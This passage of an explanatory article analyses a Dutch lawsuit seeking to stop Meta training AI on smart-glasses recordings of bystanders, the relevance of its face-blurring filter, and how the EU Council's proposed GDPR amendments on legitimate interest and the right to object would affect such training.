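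If secretly filming someone is a crime, blurring their face on a server afterwards does not undo it, so the filter has little bearing on the criminal law argument. A ban on sales would protect people from new recordings, but it would not show whether the annotators' complaints were accurate.

Soares reports that the groups also want changes to glasses people already own, and an order stopping Meta from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. The filter could matter here, because Meta might argue that blurred recordings no longer show anyone identifiable. The judges would then have to decide whether blurring a face is enough to anonymise a person, and perhaps how reliably Meta's software blurs faces. They may not go into much technical detail, since they plan to rule within four weeks of the hearing.

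If the court banned the training, Meta could comply without a better face detector by excluding every picture the glasses take in the Netherlands. But an order limited to training might still let annotators look at Dutch pictures for other reasons, such as checking whether the assistant had answered a question properly, so it might not protect bystanders who object to being watched.

### How the EU Council would change the rules on training

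EU governments are meanwhile trying to change the GDPR. On 21 October, the Council of the EU, which represents them, agreed its position on a package of amendments known as the data omnibus. The Council still has to agree a final text with the European Parliament before the amendments can become law.

Two of the changes affect pictures from the glasses. First, the Council's text would explicitly recognise legitimate interest as a legal basis for AI training. The GDPR does not currently mention AI training, so a company that relies on legitimate interest has to argue that training qualifies. The second change concerns the right to object, which lets people ask a company to stop using their data. The European Commission's original proposal would have made this right unconditional for AI training, but the Council removed that provision.

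| Version | Legitimate interest as a basis for AI training | Right to object to AI training |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR today | Possible, but the law does not mention training | The person gives reasons; the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds |
| Commission's proposal | Explicitly recognised | Unconditional |
| Council's position | Explicitly recognised | Much as today |

Kleanthi Sardeli, the NOYB lawyer, told Soares that the Council's text would reduce people's control over their data and let companies keep training "without obstacles". This is true compared with the Commission's proposal, but people would keep roughly the same right to object as they have under current law. The more important change for Meta is the explicit legal basis, which would make it harder for opponents to argue that training on bystanders' pictures always requires consent.

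Meta would presumably still have to show that people's interests do not outweigh its own, so the quality of its filter would still matter. The Commission's proposal also contained an exception for sensitive data that accidentally ends up in training material. To use the exception, a company would have to take steps to keep such data out and remove any it found, unless removal took disproportionate effort. If the exception survives the negotiations, Meta would have a legal reason to look for nudity and medical letters as well as faces.

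For bystanders, the difference between the two versions of the right to object may be smaller than it looks. Many never learn that someone has filmed them. If a bystander does object, Meta would have to search the unblurred originals for that person's face to exclude pictures of them, whereas it can easily exclude a wearer's pictures because it knows which account they came from.
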